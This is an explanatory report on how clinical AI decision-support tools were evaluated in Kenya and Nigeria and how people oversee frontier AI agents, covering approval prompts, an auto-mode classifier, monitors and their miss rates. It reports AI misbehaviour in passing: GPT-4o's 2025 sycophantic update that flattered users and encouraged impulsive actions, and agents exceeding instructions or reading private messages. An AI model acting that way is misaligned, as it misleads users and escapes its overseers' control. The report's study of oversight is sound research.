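The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. OpenAI funded it, took part in the analysis and selected 108 physicians to judge the quality of care. The physicians read the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In visits from March onwards, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

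In the first month, the reductions had been only 6% and 4%, and both could have been due to chance. The improvement between the two periods fits the pattern in the left-in-red rate, but it is uncertain because the margins of error are wide.

The physicians' ratings also provide a test of the colours. For each category, Korom and colleagues compared the error rate in visits where the tool's last response was red, yellow or green:

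| Last response | Diagnostic errors | Treatment errors | Errors in ordering tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

For diagnosis and treatment, red visits contained more errors than green ones. But physicians found a diagnostic error in one of every five visits with a green response for diagnosis, and a treatment error in one of every three with a green response for treatment, so a clinician who took the green tick as an all-clear would often be wrong. For test ordering, the colour gave no useful information.

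Two physicians who read the same notes agreed on whether there was an error only somewhat more often than chance (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their disagreement makes the error rates unreliable, but it is more likely to hide a difference between the two groups than to create one, because the physicians did not know who had the tool.

The improvement came with longer visits. The median was 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Clinicians spent most of the extra time on visits in which the tool ran many checks.

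### Better care or better notes?

Clinicians with the tool also began to receive fewer red alerts. The share of visits that started red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% among clinicians who saw no alerts. A change in the patients or the tool's thresholds should have affected both groups, so the fall must have come from the clinicians who saw the alerts. Korom and colleagues think these clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes.

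But there are other ways to avoid an alert. Suppose the tool flags that the notes on a feverish child don't mention whether the neck is stiff. With the next feverish child, one clinician may examine the neck and record the result. Another may have always examined the neck and now writes it down. A third may write "no neck stiffness" without looking. The alert disappears in all three cases, but only the first clinician's examination has improved.

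Notes did get longer with the tool, reaching a median of about 600 characters by the end of the study, compared with 490 without it. But alongside the fall in red alerts about history-taking, initial red alerts about treatment fell by 10 to 15 percentage points, and a clinician can't usually make a wrong prescription look right just by writing more. This suggests that learning explains at least some of the fall.

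Other evidence also suggests that clinicians wrote their notes to satisfy the tool. Korom and colleagues had two OpenAI models rate the notes as well, and both models' ratings showed larger improvements than the physicians' ratings did. GPT-4.1's ratings showed 22% fewer treatment errors, compared with 13% fewer in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the reason may be Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. The clinicians had spent weeks adjusting their notes to satisfy a similar model. The physicians' smaller figure is more trustworthy, but they also saw only the notes.

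Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visits and reached fewer than 40% of them. Among those reached, 3.8% of the group with the tool and 4.3% of the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain.

### The randomised trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report a separate trial, funded by the Gates Foundation, to measure the effect on patients. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without version 2 and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Unlike in the earlier study, nobody offered clinicians extra incentives to use the tool.

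The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. It included coming back with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or a death. Researchers telephoned patients on days 3 and 14. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians, who did not know whether the clinician had the tool, decided which events counted as treatment failures.

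The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, though, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). This result is compatible with a large benefit, no effect or a slight harm.

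The raw figures slightly favour working without the tool, and the adjusted figure favours working with it. This can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly over clinics with different failure rates. An invented example shows how:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
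| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The tool reduces treatment failures at both clinics, but the combined failure rate is higher with the tool because most patients in the tool group went to the clinic where treatment fails more often. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

The two groups of patients in the Kenyan trial were spread very unevenly across clinics because the trial randomised clinicians, who work at different clinics and see different numbers of patients. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the group without it, while Pipeline had 90 and 585, and Kawangware had 329 and 24. The adjusted analysis mostly compares patients within the same clinic and prevents a few busy clinicians from dominating the result.

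The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate. Agweyu and colleagues also found that the estimate favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their model pulls a clinic's estimate towards the overall average when the clinic has few failures. Neither figure establishes that the tool helped or harmed patients.

### Too few failures to count

The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, but few medical tools have an effect that large, and most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* quotes an estimate from Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, that detecting a meaningful difference would require about 139,000 people. The published paper gives a similar estimate of more than 100,000 for detecting modest differences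 in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

The number of patients needed depends heavily on how small a benefit the researchers want to detect. Detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%, a drop close to the adjusted estimate, would take about 32,000 patients. Detecting a fall to 1.75% would take about 139,000. Both figures come from a standard calculation that uses the trial's allowance for similarities among one clinician's patients. The smaller fall would spare one patient in 400 a treatment failure, which may be worthwhile for a tool that costs four cents a patient.

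Contamination could also have hidden a benefit, because clinicians with and without the tool worked in the same clinics. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the control group had probably just used the tool for up to eleven weeks and may have kept some of what they learned.

Return visits alone may also be a misleading outcome measure. In the earlier study, Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. The first group may have been satisfied because they got the medicine they wanted. A tool that stops clinicians from prescribing needless antibiotics could therefore lead more patients to seek further care, which might look like treatment failure. This probably made little difference in the trial, since antibiotic prescribing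 for fever barely changed.

### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial to see whether the advice was good and what clinicians did with it:

| Question | Panel's answers |
|---|---|
| Was the advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely 49.4%, mostly 42.4%, neutral 4.0%, somewhat unsafe or inappropriate 3.1%, unsafe and inappropriate 1.1% |
| Did the clinician follow it? | Fully 19.5%, partly 57.3%, not at all 23.2% |
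| Was the clinician's decision to follow it or not justified? | Yes 28.4%, no 71.6% |

About 92% of the advice was at least mostly sound, but clinicians followed less than a fifth of it in full. Partial compliance is hard to interpret. In its last answer, the panel judged 716 decisions unjustified, but clinicians had rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases, so they had followed some or all of it in at least 484 of the unjustified decisions. In many of these, the clinician probably corrected one problem but left a more important one, for example by adding a missing temperature reading but keeping a needless antibiotic.

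A clinic could thus use the same records to report that its staff acted on 77% of red alerts or on 20%. The lower figure is closer to the panel's view of how well clinicians used the advice. It also suggests that a better model would solve only part of the problem. Newer models have overtaken GPT-4o, which the trial used, but most of its red-alert advice was already good enough to follow.

The review covered only red alerts, so it can't show how often the tool gave a green tick to a dangerous plan.

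### Judging the notes and judging the care

Both Kenyan studies found better notes, and neither found a clear benefit for patients. One explanation is that the benefit is real but too small to detect. Another is that the tool improved the notes more than the care. A reviewer can check whether the diagnosis fits the recorded symptoms and the treatment fits the diagnosis, but a consistent record may still be wrong if the clinician never noticed a symptom.

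In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested this with a different tool at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic then examined the same patient, without using the health worker's findings, and provided the actual treatment. Finally, the physician rated both of the health worker's plans without being told which was the revised one.

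After seeing the feedback, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and in 95% of visits they said the model had helped them provide better care. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans and in only about one percentage point fewer of the revised plans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The revised plans left out needed medicines slightly less often but included more tests that the physicians thought were useless.

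Abaluck and colleagues then gave the notes of 59 of these patients to academic doctors who had never met them. They had picked patients for whom the on-site physician had seen serious potential harm in the original plan, or a large difference between the two plans. The two groups of doctors rated the same plans differently:

| Problem | Academic doctors: original plans | Change after feedback | On-site physicians: original plans | Change after feedback |
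|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 63% | −16 points | 93% | −4 points |
| Risk of short-term harm | 50% | −13 points | 91% | −5 points |
| Risk of long-term harm | 20% | −8 points | 47% | −7 points |

All three improvements in the academic doctors' ratings were statistically significant, and none of those in the on-site physicians' ratings were. With only 59 patients, chance could explain part of the gap. The two groups of doctors hardly differed on long-term harm. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic doctors, who had more training, may have better understood the long-term danger. The on-site physicians may have known that a patient had come for a different problem or was unlikely to keep up the treatment. Abaluck and colleagues can't say which group was right.

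Laboratory tests, which didn't depend on anyone's opinion, gave little evidence that the tool helped. After the feedback, health workers ordered 27 more tests for anaemia and 15 more for urinary infections, and each set found one new case. They also avoided 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, but dropped one that would have been positive. In that case, the model had advised confirming malaria with a test before treating it, but the health worker removed the test and kept the medicine. Overall, the feedback did not significantly improve the match between patients' test results and their planned treatment.

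The health workers were also poor at filtering the advice. The model suggested nearly four changes per patient. About 53% of the suggestions would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 58% of those the health workers accepted. If the physician's plan is the right standard, they chose only slightly better than at random.

Part of the problem was that the model received only what the health worker had written. When the researchers gave it the physician's observations instead, its advice about tests improved slightly. A tool that reads notes can make up for a missing observation only if it prompts the clinician to go back to the patient. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, described such a case to NPR. A baby had a fever and a stuffy nose, and a yellow alert pointed out the baby's fast heart rate and advised checking the heart. Njeri listened, heard an abnormal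 sound and referred the baby to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

The Nigerian results do not carry over directly to Kenya. The health workers did not treat the patients, so the study could not measure outcomes, and they faced no pressure from patients who wanted a particular medicine. They were trained differently from clinical officers and did not receive months of coaching. Outside the study, they would have referred 77% of these patients to a physician. But at Penda, as in the Nigerian review that favoured the tool, the doctors whose ratings showed fewer errors had read the notes without seeing the patients. Penda could find out how much this matters by having a second clinician examine a random sample of patients, which would require far fewer than 139,000 people.

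## How people oversee frontier AI models in use

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Ordinary users do much of the oversight of these models. In a chat, a notice warns users that the model can make mistakes and advises them to check its answers. When a model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps, it may stop to ask the user to approve an action such as running a command. When it finishes, the user has to review the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users must therefore try to get the task done while also judging whether each step is safe, with little help in deciding which steps deserve attention.

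A sepsis alert flags a minority of patients, whereas a notice that appears with every AI answer doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong. A prompt before nearly every command is almost as uninformative, because its positive predictive value (the share of flagged commands that are dangerous) is little higher than the share of all commands that are dangerous. Users have to tell dangerous commands from safe ones almost entirely on their own.

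### What Claude Code's users approve

Claude Code is a software-writing agent from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. By default, it originally asked users before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. An earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but thinks such a high rate means many users approve by reflex.

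The approval rate alone is weak evidence for this, because even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly every prompt if dangerous commands are rare. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work, compared with 3% of prompts. That gap doesn't measure attention either, since a user may reject a safe plan because another approach seems better.

Users' settings show more clearly that many find the prompts a burden. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off. The 97% figure therefore covers only the prompts that users still see.

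### A test with dangerous commands

To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor, and the testers knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran. The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier behind "auto mode", a setting in which a model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%.

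The published figures are enough to reconstruct how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the testers and the classifier, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is less than one percentage point more than the classifier caught alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands it missed were also harder for people to recognise.

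The announcement calls the participants "paid professional testers", while the caption of the company's chart, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, calls them "paid developers". Neither description shows whether they used Claude Code in their own jobs. They may have been careless because they worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk. But they knew they were being evaluated and the commands were clearly dangerous, which should have made refusal more likely. The 13.6% is therefore an uncertain guide to how a developer would behave on a real project, though it is low enough to cast serious doubt on approval prompts as a safeguard.

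Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. Alert fatigue would produce this pattern. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the command's position at random. If the fastest workers saw the most prompts, differences between testers could explain part of the decline.

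People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants, who had no professional background in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond the assigned task, for example by reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. They saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and had reason to refuse more than a third of them. In Anthropic's test, a tester might see dozens of harmless prompts and one dangerous one. The two studies also involved different people and actions, but their results fit the earlier finding that people miss more when problems are rare.

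In a second group, a model reviewed the actions first and passed 10 of the 18 to the participants, including all 7 that overreached. An offline test on these actions would have given the model a sensitivity of 100%. But the participants approved 46% of the overreach, so together they and the model stopped only 54%, no better than people who reviewed everything themselves. Some of these approvals were probably harmless, because Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, even if the participant was happy to allow it. For example, 84% of this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

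### What the classifier's figure omits

The 89% measures only sensitivity, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the same test, but the earlier article gives one for an earlier version of the classifier. On 10,000 real actions from the company's own employees, that version blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

The share of dangerous actions that the classifier misses depends on the cases:

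| Test cases | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Real actions in which Claude exceeded its instructions (earlier version) | 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data outside (earlier version) | 5.7% |
| Invented attacks by the safety company Apollo Research (after improvements) | 7% |
| Dangerous commands in the test with paid testers | 11% |

The first row is closest to ordinary use, but it covers only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The classifier also doesn't review routine actions such as reading files and editing those within the project, partly because users can undo such edits.

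If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the earlier version would correctly block about 8 of every 10,000 actions and wrongly block about 40, so only one block in six would be right. False alarms at that rate would wear out hospital staff, but in Claude Code the block goes to the agent, which usually looks for a safer way to proceed. The software returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The classifier can therefore raise many false alarms without tiring anyone, although the agent may waste time or abandon a reasonable approach.

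Anthropic found that in most of the earlier version's misses, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. An attentive user has an advantage in judging this because they know what they meant by the original request. The paid testers had little chance to use this advantage because the commands in their test were obviously dangerous and unrelated to any project of their own.

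Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review, using a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because these are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, they could differ even if the two modes were equally dangerous. For example, if such harm occurred in 24 of every 100,000 sessions in both modes, and the software flagged all 24 as part of a total of 380 flagged sessions with manual approval and 1,000 in auto mode, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Users also chose their own mode, so they may have used the two for different work.

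Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Anthropic benefits commercially when agents work longer without stopping, and it commissioned or ran all the tests. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agrees that a classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of the claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

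Anthropic set out to show that auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, and the evidence supports that fairly well. The evidence doesn't show that the classifier is safer than someone who reads every command. Anthropic wrote in the earlier article that for such a user, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". In the August announcement, it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

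### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Six months before that announcement, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how users' habits change with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of work between user messages), compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions.

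Anthropic sees this as a change of method rather than a loss of care. New users check each action beforehand, while experienced users watch the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This may well be a better use of attention. Claude judged that only 0.8% of agents' actions on the company's public API were irreversible, and users can often correct mistakes in the rest afterwards. The argument is weakest for irreversible actions such as permanent deletions, because mistakes there would do the most harm and stepping in afterwards is too late.

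The same figures could also fit users who pay less attention. Someone who approves each action can refuse one at the prompt, but under automatic approval the only way to stop the agent is to interrupt it. Suppose that users interrupt 1% of turns in sessions with manual approval and 21% in sessions with automatic approval. If automatic sessions then grow from 20% to 40% of the total, the average rises from 5% to 9%, even though users are no more watchful in either kind of session. This shift is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because that would take such a wide gap between the two kinds of session, but it probably explains some of it. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed, even at the start, from those who gave up after ten.

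Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Preventing a dangerous action is not among the five common reasons Anthropic lists. Users may be watching closely for mistakes in the code while paying little attention to commands that could do damage elsewhere.

A survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this worry. It found that 57% watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary, but 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Reviewing the code cannot replace checking the actions, because a command can delete data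 or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy made up for it with other precautions. These developers tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access. Developers working on systems where a failure could injure someone also reported less scrutiny for six of the seven types of action. Developers' priorities seemed sensible in one respect, since fewer of them often approved access to passwords and other sensitive files with little or no scrutiny (21%) than did so for access to the internet and outside services (36%). The answers are self-reported, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing careless, duplicate and suspicious ones.

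Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use agents in software work and surveyed another 115. They found that people sensibly adjust their scrutiny to a task's risk and importance, but also adjust it to time pressure, which is a poor guide to how much scrutiny a task needs. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a considered preference. A product that stops asking after a long run of approvals could therefore turn a tired user's habit into a lasting rule.

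Both explanations are probably true of some users. To find out which matters more, researchers would need to know what share of dangerous actions new and experienced users stop, whether at a prompt or by interrupting. Neither the usage study nor the surveys measured this.

### When the work looks fine

People who review an AI's finished work sometimes accept it without careful checking. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of AI about times they had done this. Some did it deliberately, because the task mattered little or they were in a hurry. Others checked less carefully after a run of good results. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said. Several noticed the lapse only when something went visibly wrong, such as when an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

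The interviewees also described staying busy without thinking about the content, for example by approving commands or repeatedly telling the agent to fix an error. A log of such a session would show plenty of human involvement. The researchers asked specifically about lapses, so the interviews show what lapses are like but not how common they are.

Dissanayake and colleagues then tested 36 people in a laboratory. Each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks, and some of the agent's solutions contained a planted defect. Before handing in a solution, participants had to run automated checks, a simple oversight tool in which a failed check serves as the flag. Participants readily spotted the defects that made a check fail. When the checks passed despite a defect, they fixed it in only 28 of 71 cases (39%), even though they had been told in the instructions that the checks covered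 only basic functions.

This 39% is the quantity *u0* in the formula for team sensitivity, the share of problems that users find when the tool is silent. Nobody did the tasks without the checks, so the experiment can't show whether a pass made people less careful. It does show where their reviews fell short:

| How the review ended | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
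| The participant added only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The participant tested for a different problem | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

Most participants who missed a defect had therefore made some effort to check. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants also rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company that asked its developers whether they had reviewed the agent's work, or how confident they were in it, would learn little about whether the work was sound.

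A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with a failed check, but 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the effect may be much smaller than it looks. Detection varied from 8% to 75% between tasks, so a different choice of defects could have produced a very different average.

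### The same gap in medical advice

The next two cases show the same gap between a model's test results and what happens when people use it, though neither involves an oversight tool.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked them to imagine having the symptoms at home. Participants had to name possible causes and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever source they would normally use.

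The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3% when the researchers gave them the full descriptions directly. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. These participants were no better at choosing an action than people without a model, and worse at identifying conditions.

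Information was lost at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, often because users had left out important symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. Users then left many of the models' correct suggestions out of their final answers. About 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 39% of those in users' final answers, so users were only slightly better than chance at picking the correct ones. The Nigerian health workers had the same difficulty with their model's advice.

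A warning in a chat can fail at either of these points. Two participants described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The model correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Even if both had received the right warning, each would still have had to believe it and act on it.

Two kinds of test without human participants would have missed the problem. On medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions, the models sometimes scored above 80% where participants using them scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing patients, who named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients' results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

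The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models are much more capable. A better model might ask about symptoms that users leave out, which would address the first loss, but only a new study with real users can show whether it does. The participants were also not ill. Real patients may describe their symptoms more fully than someone working from a written scenario, or less clearly if they are frightened.

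### A release that users liked

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

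The update generally did well in offline evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour. OpenAI had also tried it with a small number of real users, who seemed to prefer it to the old version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none had explicitly identified sycophancy, and no test before release measured it. OpenAI decided to trust the favourable results over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

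The comparison among users was a live evaluation, but it measured the wrong outcome, using things such as thumbs-up ratings, preferences and how much people used the model. A person may enjoy an answer that encourages a bad decision, just as some of Penda's patients may have been content with medicines they didn't need. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, which OpenAI believes probably made the model more agreeable. Part of the test therefore measured the same thing the training had rewarded, so it was a poor check on whether the training had gone too far.

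A short comparison may also miss effects that build up over many conversations. In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday the problem was clear from early use. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the measurements look good. This account comes from OpenAI and doesn't include an estimate of how many people acted on bad advice in those few days.

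## What frontier AI evaluations could borrow from medicine

OpenAI tried its sycophantic update to GPT-4o on real users before releasing it, but measured what they liked rather than whether the model harmed them. Clinical researchers name a trial's main outcome in advance and often set rules for stopping early. Several of these researchers' methods would work for evaluating frontier AI, sometimes faster than in a hospital. But AI models change within months, some of their users are hostile, and a model may behave differently when it is watched.

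### Scoring the reviewer and the tool together

To find out whether a tool helps reviewers, a company has to compare the reviewers alone, the tool alone and the two together. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend the same three conditions for misuse studies, which measure how much a frontier model adds to a person's ability to cause harm. They calculate an "uplift" ratio by dividing the performance of the person and AI together by the person's performance alone, and a "synergy" ratio by dividing it by the performance of whichever does better alone.

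A company that combines human reviewers with a classifier should report how the combination compares with each alone. In Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 6.6 times as many commands as the testers alone, but only 1.01 times as many as the classifier alone. Reporting only the first figure could credit the reviewers with stopping commands that the classifier caught.

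*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for how much human review an agent needs. Evaluators run the agent on representative cases, try different rules for when a person should check its work, and choose the rule that requires the least review while reaching a target reliability. They then freeze that rule and test it on new cases. In 750 audits of patients' records, GPT-5.4 working alone was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Over 10,000 audits, GPT-5.4 would need 960 more reviews, even though it would rank slightly higher on an accuracy leaderboard.

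In these audits, evaluators can replay saved results under each rule because people review finished work. Evaluators have to run an agent again for every rule, because refusing a command in the middle of a task changes what the agent does next. They also need a model of how reviewers perform. The result will be too optimistic if they assume that reviewers correct every error they are sent, so evaluators should measure reviewers' accuracy first.

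### A silent phase on real traffic

A company could run a new monitor on live agent sessions and hide its flags from reviewers. Before looking at the results, it would fix the threshold, the minimum sensitivity and the number of flags reviewers can handle. The trial would measure how many dangerous actions the monitor catches, how many reviewers already catch without it, and whether flags arrive in time.

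OpenAI does something similar with its staff's use of its models. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which probes read a model's internal activity, another model reviews its behaviour, AI agents investigate suspicious cases, and people respond. OpenAI tests the system by running it on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing current internal traffic, and having testers try to defeat it. The audits come closest to a silent trial, because records of past incidents include only failures that somebody noticed.

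Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Finding the dangerous actions a monitor misses may cost more. Suppose that agents take a million actions in a week, 1,000 of them dangerous, and the monitor flags 10,000 actions, including 800 of the dangerous ones. That leaves 200 dangerous actions among the 990,000 it didn't flag. To find 20 of those 200 by random sampling, reviewers would have to read about 99,000 unflagged actions, which would take 1,650 hours at a minute each.

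Evaluators can reduce this work by sampling more heavily from actions that scored just below the threshold or that a different monitor scored as suspicious, then adjusting the totals to correct for the uneven sampling. But they will still find very few of the dangerous actions that every monitor scores as harmless.

The company should leave its existing safeguards on during the trial and send the new monitor's most serious flags to someone who can intervene. Unlike a hospital, it can also copy an agent's session into an isolated environment and run it forward with and without the flag to estimate what would have happened.

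### A small release with rules for stopping

After the silent phase, the company would show the flags to a few reviewers or users. It would measure how often they act on correct flags, how long they take, what they find when the tool flags nothing, and whether they switch the tool off. The company would need to choose the size of this release carefully, because even a small share of a popular product's users can be a lot of people. In April 2025, 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users was about 5 million people, nearly 50 times as many as took part in the Swedish breast-screening trial.

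Users' reactions can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using reasoning models to search real conversations for signs that the model failed to help, including signs that users give unconsciously. This might reveal, for example, that people keep undoing an agent's work soon after they approve it. It would be less useful for detecting sycophancy, since a user pleased with bad advice may give no such sign.

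The company should write its stopping rules before the release. It might pause the release if the tool misses an action that causes serious harm, or if reviewers act on fewer than half of the correct flags. Frequent checks produce false alarms. If each of 20 independent daily checks has a 5% chance of stopping a good tool by mistake, the chance that at least one does so is 64%. Researchers therefore need to require stronger evidence at each check before stopping, except where a single event is serious enough to stop the release. The process also causes delay and requires engineers to be ready to restore the old version.

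### Choosing at random who sees the flags

To find out how much the flags help, the company needs to assign them at random. It should usually randomise by reviewer or team rather than by action, to limit contamination between the two groups. AI companies already run randomised comparisons of product versions, so the extra work is mainly in judging outcomes and recruiting enough reviewers.

The company can limit the harm from withholding flags by keeping automatic blocks on the most dangerous actions for everyone and randomising only the additional warnings. If the warnings have already proved useful, it can compare two ways of showing them.

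Vaccaro and colleagues want safety studies to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters, because overlooking a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. This takes about two-thirds more participants than the usual 80% standard requires. They also warn against treating "no significant difference" as proof of safety. A company that wants to replace human review with software should show that any loss of protection is smaller than a limit it set beforehand, much as the Swedish trial did for interval cancers.

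### Harmless test cases in the queue

Real threats are very rare in airport security, so software measures screeners' vigilance by occasionally projecting the image of a weapon onto the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Afterwards, it tells the screener that the image was a test. Evans and colleagues used the same idea when they slipped mammograms with known cancers into radiologists' ordinary work.

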